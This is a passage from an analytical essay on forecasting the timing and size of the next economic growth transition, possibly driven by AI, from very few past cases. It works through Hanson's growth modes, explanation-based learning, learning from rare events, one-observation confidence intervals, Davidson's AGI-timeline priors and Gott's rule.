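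One of his reasons is the number of generations in each doubling time. If a generation is 25 years, hunters had about 9,000 generations to pull ahead of their neighbours while the economy doubled once. Farmers had 36, and in the industrial era the economy doubles in less than one. Another reason is that people have become better at sharing information. An animal species with a useful new trait mostly spreads by displacing others, but a country can copy a steam engine. Finally, economies depend on each other over larger areas than they used to. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole pulled well ahead of everyone else.

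Hanson conceded that the argument about generations depends on how long a generation lasts. It could easily fail for software, which can be copied in minutes and might go through many generations in a doubling time of a week. A commenter on the post objected to the argument about copying, saying that a company that keeps its AI on its own servers is much harder to imitate than a farmer or a mill owner. The argument from interdependence seems the strongest of the three, though Western Europe, which made most of the early gains, is still a small part of the world.

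Hanson made a similar argument in a more recent interview with the writer Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, which followed Yudkowsky's 2023 appearance on the Bankless podcast. He put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1 per cent. He argued that the world has grown fairly steadily for a long time, with any one innovation or organisation usually making only a small difference, so it would be very surprising if a system that hardly anyone had noticed suddenly outgrew everything else. He compared AI systems to corporations, which are more capable than any individual and can improve themselves, but not very fast.

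This is compatible with his forecast of a new growth mode, because a whole economy can speed up without any single part of it taking over. But he is using history in a different way. In 2008 he warned readers not to ignore rare jumps in a record that is otherwise steady, and in the interview the steadiness itself is the evidence. Someone who had applied the second argument to the world economy in 1700 would have been confident that no Industrial Revolution was coming. (Hanson's long debate with Yudkowsky, of which this is a part, also concerned what the evolution of human brains shows.)

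### What two speed-ups can show

To test whether Hanson's range of a week to a month is cautious enough for a forecast from two cases, suppose that the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the speed-ups of 250 for farming and 60 for industry. Speed-ups multiply, so it is natural to work with their logarithms. On that scale, a factor of ten above the typical value is as surprising as a factor of ten below. Suppose also that these logarithms follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose centre and spread are unknown.

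The natural logarithms of 250 and 60 are 5.52 and 4.09. Their mean is 4.81, which corresponds to a typical speed-up of about 122 times, and their standard deviation is 1.01. A forecast has to allow for error in the estimated mean as well as for the scatter of the next case, which raises the spread to 1.01 × √(1 + ½) = 1.24. The range for the next speed-up is then:

4.81 ± m × 1.24

The multiplier *m* depends on how sure the forecaster wants to be. If the true spread were known, 1.96 would be enough for a 95 per cent range. But here the only evidence about the spread is the gap between two numbers, which gives one degree of freedom. The multiplier has to be far larger because the two numbers may be close together by luck.

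| Chance of containing the next speed-up | Multiplier | Speed-up | New doubling time, starting from 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 36 to 420 times | 154 days to 13 days |
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.7 to 5,500 times | 5.5 years to 1 day |
| 95% | 12.7 | 0.00002 to 800 million times | 800,000 years to 0.6 seconds |

The forecast in the top row looks useful and is close to Hanson's own. The range in the bottom row excludes almost nothing, since it runs from an economy that grows more slowly than that of the first hunters to one that doubles in less time than it takes to say a word. The calculation gives about an 8 per cent chance that growth slows down, which Hanson's definition of a transition rules out. On the same assumptions, the chance that the new doubling time falls between a week and a month is only about 22 per cent.

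With so little data, a small change in the inputs makes a large difference to the result. In Hanson's CES model, the two speed-ups are about 246 and 144. Because these are closer together, the 95 per cent range shrinks to between about half and 68,000 times, even though there is no new historical evidence.

A third case would help much more. Hanson estimated that the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years before human ancestors began to double in number every 230,000 years, a speed-up of about 148 times. Adding this to the speed-ups of 250 and 60 cuts the 95 per cent range for the next speed-up to between 3.6 and 4,700 times, which means a doubling time of between about four years and a little over a day. The middle half of the range of doubling times narrows to between three and twelve weeks.

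Most of this improvement comes from simply having a third speed-up, which lowers the 95 per cent multiplier from 12.7 to 4.3. Even a third speed-up as far out of line as 2,000 times would give a range of about 0.05 to 2 million, still far narrower than the range from two cases. The choice of biological quantity also matters little. Hanson's sources had the body mass of the largest animals doubling every 70 million years, which would make the speed-up about 300 instead of 148.

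The main question is whether biology belongs in the sample. Hanson acknowledged that brain growth is not obviously growth in world output, but included it because it seemed to be the relevant process before humans spread. If including it is a mistake, the narrower range is unjustified. Critics dispute the other cases too, and the calculation assumes that all the transitions, including the next, come from one distribution, which cannot be tested by calculating from the speed-ups.

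The date of the next transition is no easier to estimate than its size. The same method, applied to the nine doublings of the hunting era and the seven of the farming era, gives about a 23 per cent chance that an era lasts more than ten doublings. The industrial era had already reached ten by 2008. Given that, the method puts the median for its end at about 12.6 doublings, or around 2048, with a one in four chance that it continues past 2120. It is therefore misleading to call the industrial era overdue to end just because it has lasted for more doublings than the previous two.

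Current forecasts of growth from AI are mostly much lower than Hanson's. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) reports predictions from people in the AI industry and its commentators that range from 10 per cent a year to a doubling every year. Even annual doubling would be only about 15 times the present pace, a smaller jump than either farming or industry brought. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 per cent a year is a more reasonable expectation for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, which would not be a transition in Hanson's sense. The two past speed-ups give some reason to think that a new growth mode, if one comes, would be faster than any of these forecasts, but they are far too few to show that the lower forecasts are wrong.

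## The view that one case studied closely can teach enough

A forecaster with only two or three past speed-ups to work from cannot narrow the range of outcomes much by statistics, and more speed-ups are unlikely to occur soon. Another approach is to study one event closely enough to explain it, then look for other cases where the explanation holds. Rao defended this approach in *Learning from One Data Point*, taking it from a branch of AI research whose members were quite precise about when it works.

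### Many cases or much background knowledge

Rao distinguishes two ways to learn, statistics and reasoning. Statistics needs many cases and handles only a few variables. To find out whether people buy more beer on Fridays, a shop can compare its sales by day of the week without knowing why people drink. Reasoning needs only one case but a large stock of background knowledge, much of it rough and not numerical. Someone who can use that knowledge to explain why the case turned out as it did can apply the same explanation elsewhere.

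He also argues against waiting on practical grounds, because by the time there are enough cases for a statistical test, it may be too late to act on the answer. This applies even more to the Singularity than to business, since a company can test another marketing email next week, while a forecaster who wanted thirty transitions would need more than two dozen that haven't happened yet. Urgency can justify acting on the best available guess without making that guess more accurate.

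Rao accepts that some explanations are more secure than others. Someone who knows the rules of chess can be certain why a checkmate is a checkmate, but not how a game that begins with the Sicilian Defence will go. There are too many possible games, so players learn typical stories of how such games develop. Teachers of military and business strategy use cases in this looser way. Rao recommends using both reasoning and statistics, with statistics kept for the questions that reasoning cannot settle.

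He estimated that careful thought about one case would be right nine times out of ten, but gave no count of his own successes and failures. One of his examples suggests that he was too optimistic. He said that anyone could have worked out, just by thinking, that religious people report being happier than atheists. A reader replied that, according to an article in Scientific American Mind, this is true only in societies that value religion highly, such as the United States, and that religious people in China and some European countries report being less happy. If so, the result depends on the country, and thinking about one American believer would not have revealed that.

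### What a program can learn from one checkmate

The chess example comes from explanation-based learning, a method that several AI researchers developed in the early 1980s. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, set out a general version of it, in which a program starts with four things. For a checkmate with two rooks, they would be:

- A goal concept, which is the definition of checkmate: the king is under attack and its side has no legal move that ends the attack.
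- A training example, which is one position. Suppose Black has only a king, on the square e8 at the top edge of the board. White has rooks on a8 and b7, and a king far away on g1. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.)
- A domain theory, which is the rules of chess.
- An operationality criterion, which requires the answer to use features that a player can see at a glance, such as which row a piece is on. Without this requirement, the definition of checkmate would already count as the answer and there would be nothing to learn.

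The program first explains the example by proving from the rules that it is a checkmate. The rook on a8 attacks the king along the top row, so the king is still under attack if it moves sideways to d8 or f8. Its other possible squares, d7, e7 and f7, are all on the row below, which the rook on b7 controls. Both rooks are too far away for the king to capture, and Black has no other piece that could capture a rook or block its path. The proof doesn't use the colour of the pieces or the names of the players, so the program can ignore them.

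In the second step, the program generalises by working backward through the proof and keeping only the conditions that each step needs. The attacking rook has to be somewhere on the king's row, but it doesn't have to be on a8. Under the resulting rule, a lone king on the edge of the board is in checkmate if one rook is on the same edge, another is on the line next to it, nothing blocks either rook, and neither rook is next to the king. From one position, the program has learned to recognise all 888 placements of a king and two rooks that satisfy this rule, counting all four edges.

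The rule gives only a sufficient condition for checkmate, so it covers only positions that are checkmates for the same reason. It would miss a checkmate by a queen, or by a rook that stands next to the king and is protected by another piece. In the same way, a perfect explanation of the Industrial Revolution would describe one way for growth to speed up, but would not show whether there are other ways or how often any of them occurs.

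DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out a related danger. If a program that knows physics had to find a way to turn electricity into light, the hint "try tungsten" would make the ordinary light bulb much easier to find, but would make the program less likely to find the neon light. Someone who learns about economic transitions from the Industrial Revolution has had a similarly strong hint, and may look for the next transition in the wrong place.

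Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that everything their method produces already follows from the domain theory, just as even the best possible chess strategy follows from the rules. A training example is useful because it shows which consequences to work out. A program given the purpose of cups could in principle derive every possible cup design, but without an example it would waste most of its effort on cups that nobody makes.

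The program takes the rules of chess as given, so the checkmate is not evidence for them. Historians, however, are unsure of the rules by which economies speed up, and they have to use the Industrial Revolution both as the event to explain and as evidence for the theory that explains it. A theory built to fit that event will fit it, so the fit is little evidence that the theory would work anywhere else.

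### When the background theory is weak

Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to assume a complete theory for most real tasks. In economics, one of their examples, no theory can prove why a particular share doubled in price over a year. A theory can suggest that the company's cash reserves might matter and that its president's middle initial probably doesn't. This helps in deciding what to examine, but many explanations remain possible.

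A false assumption in the theory also carries over into the rule learned from the case. In another of their examples, a program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another from a single case of a red box on a blue end table. Its theory includes the rule that a lighter object is safe on a heavier one, and the default assumption that an end table weighs 5 units. The program correctly ignores the colours and concludes that a box is safe on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. But the 5 is an assumed weight, not a measured one. If another end table weighs only 3 units, the rule will wrongly classify a box that weighs 4 as safe, an error that can't be detected from the single successful case.

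A historian usually has a collection of other cases, which is weaker than a set of general rules. Patrick Winston and colleagues had written a program, ANALOGY, that worked from such a collection. It recognised a cup by comparing it with familiar objects, using notes on what caused what in each. A brick is stable because its bottom is flat, and a person can lift a suitcase because it has a handle, so an object with a flat bottom and a handle should be stable and easy to lift. Mitchell and colleagues observed that such comparisons make an explanation plausible without proving it, since the program has no general rule about handles.

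DeJong and Mooney showed how this can go wrong. A cup with a suitcase handle would be a small pail, which a person could lift but not easily drink from, because the hand on the handle would be in the way. A program could avoid such mistakes by checking how every feature affects every other, but they thought this would be hopelessly slow. They preferred to let the program make the mistake, then trace the failure back to the step in the explanation that caused it.

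Hanson's comparison between copying AI and copying the steam engine may have the same weakness if companies keep their programs on their own servers. A forecaster also cannot rely on DeJong and Mooney's remedy, because the next transition might be the first failure that could expose the mistake.

### The objection about where the theory comes from

A reader of *Learning from One Data Point* asked where domain theories come from. People know the rules of chess completely because they invented them, but they have to work out the rules of an unfamiliar system by generalising from many cases. Rao had suggested that a conversation with one hippie could show how most hippies would feel about drilling for oil in Alaska. The reader answered that this works only for someone who has already learned, from many other people, that hippies tend to agree about the environment. A lawyer added that Rao would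 need to have met several hippies to know that this one was typical.

Research on learning from single examples supports the objection. According to *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, one example can be enough for people to learn a rule for rewriting a word, partly because they already have concepts such as upper case and reversed order.

Rao conceded most of this. He agreed that people constantly move between generalising and deducing, and that his head was already full of information about hippies. He objected to formal statistics, such as giving a questionnaire to a random sample of 150 hippies when a little thought would do. He told the lawyer that "one data point" was a rhetorical exaggeration, and that a closer look would probably turn up a few different types of hippie.

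This reply defends his advice to managers well, since they have met a great many customers and employees, but it helps a forecaster of the Singularity much less. The slogan now means only that one new case can be enough for someone who has seen many related ones, and nobody has seen many industrial revolutions. The forecaster's background knowledge has to come from smaller and more common events, such as inventions, price changes and the movement of skilled workers. An explanation of the Industrial Revolution should therefore be more secure where it relies only on these events than where it depends on how whole economies speed up or slow down.

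### Getting more experience out of one event

Organisations have the same problem when they try to learn from accidents. *Experiencing the Improbable* distinguishes between treating a rare event as a frequency to estimate and treating it as a unique event to make sense of. Hanson's extrapolation is an example of the first. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, were mainly interested in the second, and examined how organisations turn infrequent events into interpretations of history.

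They thought an event could become critical because of its place in history, its effect on what people believed, or its power as a metaphor. The Industrial Revolution qualifies on all three grounds. But none of them is a reason to think an event is typical, so the events people study most may be poor guides to other events.

One strategy March and colleagues describe is to experience the event more richly. In industries where serious accidents are rare, such as aviation and nuclear power, investigators examine each one in detail. They can study the weather, the equipment and the crew's decisions, and compare each with what happens on ordinary days. March and colleagues also recommend looking for several interpretations of the same event. An organisation that settles on the first plausible interpretation won't notice that another fits just as well.

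The other strategy is to simulate experience, either from events that nearly happened or from hypothetical histories, which are accounts of how things might have gone. An organisation can then learn from a sample of "fewer" than one. TWA Flight 514 crashed on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilot misunderstood an ambiguous reply from air traffic controllers. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, another airline had already warned its own pilots about a similar near miss but had not told anyone else. Pilots could have learned much the same lesson from the near miss as from the crash, without the deaths, because only a little luck separated the two outcomes.

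One person may conclude from a near miss that disaster was close, while another concludes that the safeguards worked. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure, and argue that organisations find it harder to learn from them than from obvious failures.

Southwest Flight 1455 is an extreme example. In 2000 it crashed through a metal fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach called a "slam dunk". Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study that treats the crash as a case of "normalization of deviance", in which a risky practice becomes common because it seems to do no harm. On that interpretation, earlier landings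 of this kind were near misses that looked like successes.

March and colleagues warned that nothing guarantees their methods will produce agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even survival. In *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, Rerup and Zbaracki (2021) define the two standards involved. Validity is how far a lesson helps people understand, predict and control events. Reliability, in this field, is how far an understanding is public, stable and shared, so a mistake that everyone shares still counts as reliable.

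Rerup and Zbaracki studied what four parties learned from the sinking of the ferry Estonia in 1994. They criticised earlier models for ignoring conflict by assuming that everyone wants valid new knowledge and that it then spreads to all concerned. Learning is also difficult because people tend to fall back on what they already believe. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, people are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn, and effective learning from rare events is rare. Most people who look to the Industrial Revolution for guidance about AI already have an opinion about AI, so they are not well placed to learn from the precedent.

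### The Industrial Revolution as a single case

One test is to break the Industrial Revolution into mechanisms and find out which of them people can explain from knowledge they have independently of that event. Rao did not propose this test, and he never applied his argument to the Industrial Revolution.

The effect of a machine on the work it takes over is easy to explain. A worker at a traditional wheel spun one thread at a time, while a spinning jenny let one worker spin several. Anyone can test this by building a jenny. The effect on the whole trade follows by arithmetic. Suppose a length of cloth takes ten hours of labour, eight for spinning and two for weaving. A machine that makes spinning ten times as fast cuts the total to 2.8 hours, so each worker's output rises to about 3.6 times what it was. Even if spinning took no time, output could rise only fivefold, because the weaving would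 still take two hours.

This lesson should apply to any process with several necessary steps, including AI research divided between machines and people. It is nearly as secure as the lesson from the checkmate, because the domain theory is arithmetic. But we can't use it to predict how soon somebody will speed up the remaining step; power looms, for example, did not become common until several decades after the jenny.

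The link between output and population is also fairly well understood. Output per person rises only when output grows faster than the population. Children take years to raise, so a human population rarely grows by more than 3 or 4 per cent a year, and people could become richer once industrial output could grow faster than that. Because we know why population growth has a limit, we also know what would remove it. If workers could be made in factories, as Hanson imagines, their number could grow as fast as output, and output per worker might not rise at all. This is perhaps the best example of what Rao had in mind, since understanding one case lets us conclude that the next could turn out differently. The conclusion assumes that such machines are possible, which we can't confirm by studying the Industrial Revolution.

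The explanations are much weaker on why the inventions arrived when they did and why improvement continued instead of dying out. A forecaster would draw different lessons from each of the main accounts.

| Proposed cause | What it would suggest about AI | Why it is still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive labour made machines worth inventing | High wages would encourage companies to automate | Within England, mills grew where labour was cheap |
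| Skilled craftsmen could build and improve the machines | Engineers and chipmakers could limit the pace as much as new ideas do | The comparison of English counties cannot show what a country without such skills would have done |
| Europe had built up enough useful knowledge | Several groups might make the breakthrough at about the same time | Nobody can observe a second Europe that industrialised independently |
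| Chance decided much of the timing | The date of the next transition may be unpredictable even to someone who knows its causes | One outcome cannot show how wide the range of possible dates was |

These accounts are compatible, and the truth may be a mixture. But each relies on what Mitchell and colleagues called an incomplete theory, which identifies features that plausibly mattered without proving that they were enough. The expensive-labour account also shows that reliability doesn't guarantee validity. It was fairly reliable, since several historians shared it, but the evidence from the counties counts against its simplest version.

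Near misses can settle some smaller questions, such as whether the jenny depended on one English inventor. For the larger question of how easily growth takes off, the relevant near misses would be economies that began to speed up and then stopped. Historians sometimes suggest Song-dynasty China, which had a large iron industry in the eleventh century. But this case is ambiguous in the same way as a near collision between aircraft. It could mean that the conditions for a take-off were fairly common, or that even promising starts usually failed. To choose between these readings, a historian would have to know why growth in China slowed, which is also disputed.

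Hypothetical histories are even harder to use as evidence. Engineers can simulate a near collision with some confidence because they know how aircraft fly and have records of millions of flights. A historian who imagines the past without the spinning jenny, or eighteenth-century France with better craftsmen, has to supply a theory of what would have happened next. The models that rerun English economic history are explicitly built on such a theory, so they are useful for working out what it implies but not for testing it.

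## How much a single observation can show

Crafts was right that nobody can estimate a slope from a single point, but statisticians have worked out how much one observation can show about some easier questions.

### Possible, but how variable?

One observation is enough to refute the claim that something never happens. In 1700 a careful observer might have concluded that world output could never double within a lifetime. The last two centuries proved that wrong, and we don't need a second industrial revolution to confirm it. A theory that gave the event zero probability now has a posterior probability of zero, however high its prior was.

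Steam engines and spinning machines showed that growth can speed up greatly, but not that it can do so again or that thinking machines could cause it.

It is much harder to learn how much transitions vary. The usual estimate of variance is:

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

With a single observation, the average x̄ is the observation itself and *n* − 1 is zero, so the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. A forecast from one speed-up therefore has no degrees of freedom, one fewer than Hanson's forecast from two.

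Rodríguez shows in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation* that a single observation can give a finite confidence interval for the mean. Many statisticians have concluded that it can't, a belief he calls part of the folklore of the subject.

### An interval from one measurement

Suppose *x* is one reading from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are both unknown. The interval *x* ± 9.68|*x*| contains μ at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever μ and σ are. Rodríguez heard of such intervals from the statistician Herbert Robbins, who credited an electrical engineer, Robert Machol. Gerard (2026), in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*, traces them to a 1962 paper by Abbott and Rosenblatt.

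The proof is short. Write *t* for the multiplier and suppose that μ is positive. The interval misses μ when |*x* − μ| is greater than *t*|*x*|, which happens only if *x* falls very close to zero:

−μ/(t − 1) < x < μ/(t + 1)

With *t* = 9.68, this danger zone runs from −0.115μ to 0.094μ. If σ is small compared with μ, the reading almost always falls near μ and so outside the zone. If σ is very large, the reading could fall almost anywhere, and it rarely hits so narrow a target. With *r* for the ratio μ/σ, and Φ(*z*) for the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*, the chance of a miss is:

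Φ(rt/(t − 1)) − Φ(rt/(t + 1))

The chance that the interval misses μ is highest near *r* = 1, where it is Φ(1.115) − Φ(0.906), or 0.868 − 0.818 = 0.05. The same argument works for a negative μ, and if μ is zero the interval always contains it.

This guarantee is real, but the interval is nearly useless for forecasting. The Industrial Revolution sped up growth by a factor of about 60, which is 4.09 on a natural log scale. The interval around that value runs from −35.5 to 43.7, so the typical transition could be anything from a slowdown by a factor of nearly 3 quadrillion to a speed-up by a factor of about 10 quintillion.

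*Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) points out that intervals of this kind contain zero whatever value is observed. Zero on the logarithmic scale means no change in growth, so a single transition, however large the speed-up, cannot rule out that the average transition leaves growth unchanged.

The interval *x* ± *t*|*x* − *a*| is valid for any number *a* fixed in advance, not only zero. Rodríguez shows that it is shortest on average when *a* equals the true mean, so the best choice of *a* is one's best guess of the mean before seeing the data. He remarks that this looks like Bayesian reasoning entering classical statistics.

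Gerard's example of interstellar objects shows how much the guess can matter. Before anyone had seen such an object, astronomers predicted that their average speed far from the Sun would be about 25 km/s. The first, 'Oumuamua, was discovered in 2017 and had a speed of 26.4 km/s. From this one object, Gerard calculates a 95 per cent interval for the mean of 12.2 to 39.2 km/s, centred halfway between the guess and the reading. The interval is this narrow only because the guess was so close to the reading. If the guess had been zero, the same formula would have given −242 to 268 km/s.

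The second object's speed was 32.3 km/s, and the third's, in 2025, was 58.0 km/s. With all three objects included, Gerard's interval widens to between 6.6 and 64.3 km/s. The first object happened to match expectations, which made the mean look better known than it was.

A forecaster of transitions can't use a good guess in this way, because nobody wrote down a guess at the size of the Industrial Revolution before it happened. Someone who chooses the guess *a* afterward can make the interval as narrow as they like, but then the 95 per cent guarantee no longer holds.

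Rodríguez also found that a single observation sets an upper limit on the spread, because σ is below 17|*x*| at least 95 per cent of the time. There is no lower limit unless the statistician already knows roughly how large μ could be relative to σ. For the Industrial Revolution, the upper limit is about 70 on the logarithmic scale, which is far too high to be useful. Without a lower limit, we can't rule out from one transition that all transitions are exactly the same size.

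### One transition in ten thousand years

A forecaster may care less about the size of transitions than about how often they happen. The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If we expect *m* events in a period, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is:

e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

If we see one event, a 95 per cent interval for *m* runs from about 0.025 to about 5.57. It excludes values of *m* that would make a count this high or this low surprising. At the lower limit, the chance of one or more events is 2.5 per cent (1 − e⁻ᵐ = 0.025). At the upper limit, the chance of one event or none is 2.5 per cent (e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*) = 0.025).

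In the 10,000 years since farming began, there has been one transition, to industry. The next century is a hundredth as long, so we should expect between 0.00025 and 0.0557 transitions in it. The chance of at least one is therefore between 0.025 and 5.4 per cent. The upper figure is more than 200 times the lower one.

To get a single figure, a Bayesian needs a prior for the rate. Three common choices are meant to express ignorance. One is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the rate, another is proportional to 1/√λ, and the third is flat. After one event in *T* years, each gives a posterior known as a gamma distribution, and the chance of at least one more event in the next *s* years is:

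1 − (T/(T + s))ᵃ

The exponent *a* is 1, 1.5 or 2, depending on the prior. With *T* = 10,000 and *s* = 100, the chance is 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 per cent. These figures are close together because each averages over a wide range of possible rates, and their agreement does not reduce the uncertainty about the rate.

The forecast also depends on where the record starts. If we start with the first human hunters, two million years ago, there have been two transitions instead of one, but the record is 200 times as long. With the middle prior, the chance of a transition in the next century falls to about 0.0125 per cent, or one in 8,000. This is more than a hundred times lower than the forecast from the shorter record, despite the additional transition. Hardly anyone believes that a transition was as likely in a typical century of the Stone Age as it is now, so it is probably wrong to assume a constant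 rate per year.

### Years, births or doublings

The formula works for any clock. If transitions come from people having ideas, births might be a better measure of opportunity than years. If they come when an economy reaches a certain size, doublings of output might be better. The next table uses the middle prior, and its figures for births and doublings are rough and only for illustration.

| Clock | Since farming began | In the next century | Chance of a transition | 95% interval |
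|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 10,000 | 100 | 1.5% | 0.025% to 5.4% |
| Births | 100 billion | 12 billion | 16% | 0.3% to 49% |
| Doublings of output | 15 | 5 | 35% | 0.8% to 84% |

Measuring time in doublings of output instead of years multiplies the forecast by more than 20, while switching between the two extreme priors at most doubles it. Using doublings also requires a forecast of ordinary growth. If output doubles only twice in the next century, the chance falls from 35 to 17 per cent.

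We can't tell from the number of transitions whether the right clock counts years, births or doublings. Each clock has a rate at which we would expect one transition in the record, and at that rate the chance of seeing exactly one is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. The likelihood ratio between any two clocks at these rates is therefore 1. With twenty transitions, we could check which clock spaces them most evenly, but we can't do that with only one.

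The date of the transition is some evidence against counting by calendar years. Industry began in the last 2 per cent of the years since farming began, which would be a one-in-fifty coincidence if every year were equally likely. The date doesn't help much in choosing among the faster clocks, and using it to support a clock that counts doublings of output is partly circular. Output has doubled quickly since 1800 because of the Industrial Revolution, so such a clock was bound to put the event well before the end of the record.

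### A forecast from no observations

Tom Davidson faced the same choice of clock with even less data, because the event he wanted to forecast had never happened. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, he estimated when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

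He started from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones:

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

AI research is usually dated from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Davidson counted 64 years without AGI by the end of 2020, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20 per cent by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years.

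Davidson thought this absurdly high. He looked at how long other ambitious technologies had taken and chose a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. He then had to decide how quickly failure should lower it. In his preferred version, it falls to 1 in 600 after 300 failed years, so after 64 it is 1 in 364. This makes the chance of AGI by 2036 about 4 per cent.

Davidson's estimate rose when he defined a trial by research effort or computing power instead of calendar time. His central estimate is 8 per cent if a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 15 per cent if it is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so he expected many of these trials before 2036. He gave the three definitions equal weight, reserved a tenth of the total for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived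 at 8 per cent overall. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent. He acknowledged that he had set the weights by intuition.

One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that AGI has no clear "first trial" and called the approach useless. That seems too harsh, because Davidson offered the figure as a starting point to revise with other evidence. His comparison also shows how much a forecast can depend on a clock that the forecaster may have chosen without noticing.

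As a forecast, though, the estimate is out of date. It takes only one fact from the record of AI's achievements, that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Extending the calendar version to the end of 2025, and assuming that nobody had built AGI by then either, adds five more failures and lowers the chance by 2036 from 4 to about 3 per cent, even though AI progressed very rapidly in those years. Epoch AI had already listed the neglect of such evidence as a weakness in 2022, when it thought the near-term estimates were too high because existing systems were so far from AGI. Someone correcting the estimates today would probably raise them.

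### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how long something will last from its present age alone. He thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, according to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), an early critique by the physicist Carlton Caves. The Wall was then eight years old, and Gott saw no reason to think he was visiting at a special time, so there was an even chance that he was in the middle half of the Wall's history. At the start of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

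He published the idea in *Nature*, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The title refers to Copernicus's discovery that the Earth has no special place in the solar system. For the usual 95 per cent, Gott takes the middle 95 per cent of a thing's life, which gives a future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. More generally:

P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y)

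If the industrial era is about 200 years old, the rule gives a 95 per cent chance that it will last between five and 7,800 more years, and a one-in-three chance that it will end within a century. The earlier calculation with the prior 1/λ used the same formula but gave 1 per cent, because it counted *T* from the start of farming (10,000 years) instead of the start of industry (200 years).

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reported how the rule had performed. On the day his *Nature* article appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. Forty had since closed, all within the predicted limits. The rule had also been right for 295 of the 313 heads of state and government in power that day and wrong for 17, with one case undecided.

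Caves thinks these tests miss the point. In any large group of things chosen without regard to age, about 95 per cent will be in the middle 95 per cent of their lives, almost by definition. It doesn't follow that a particular thing whose age we know has a 95 per cent chance of being there. Caves (2008) points out in a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*, that the rule would give a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120.

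Once we know that something has reached age *t*, Caves argues, all we have learned is that its total lifetime is longer than *t*. If *S*(*t*) is the chance that we would have given it, at the start, of lasting at least that long, then:

P(future ≥ Y × t) = S((1 + Y)t) / S(t)

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + *Y*) only if *S*(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*, so that no lifetime is more typical than any other. Caves accepts Gott's rule when nobody can identify a typical timescale, but people usually can.

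To press his point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his physics department. Six were over ten years old. For each of these, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott could have expected to win $3,000 overall. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won $6,000.

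Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that his rule applied to all 24 dogs, or to one picked at random. He expected it to be right for at least 22 of them. This is a fair defence of the rule's average performance, but in making it Gott conceded most of Caves's point. Gott had often applied the rule to single things of known age, such as the Berlin Wall and the human species, and a forecaster who applied it to the industrial era would be doing the same.

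Gott agreed that better information gives better forecasts. When his article appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so Gott's rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. The record of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days, and the rules on elections and term limits narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the article appeared. Gott thought his rule might be the best available for the human species, which has no comparable predecessors on record.

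Earlier cases give a forecaster more to go on for the industrial era than for the human species, but less than for Clinton. The hunting and farming eras lasted about two million years and 10,000 years, too different to suggest a typical length. It is therefore reasonable for a forecaster who counts in years to use Gott's rule, which estimates how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. The rule is harder to justify for a forecaster who counts in doublings of the economy, because both eras lasted between seven and nine doublings in Hanson's figures.

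Gott's rule also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment. Gott would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. People who ask how long the industrial era will last are often asking because AI seems likely to end it. If they are right, they are not observing the era at a random moment. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* similarly argued that if the number of people interested in the timing of AI grows exponentially until AI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling. A random person who asks should therefore expect AI much sooner than someone at a random date.

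### When one observation is decisive

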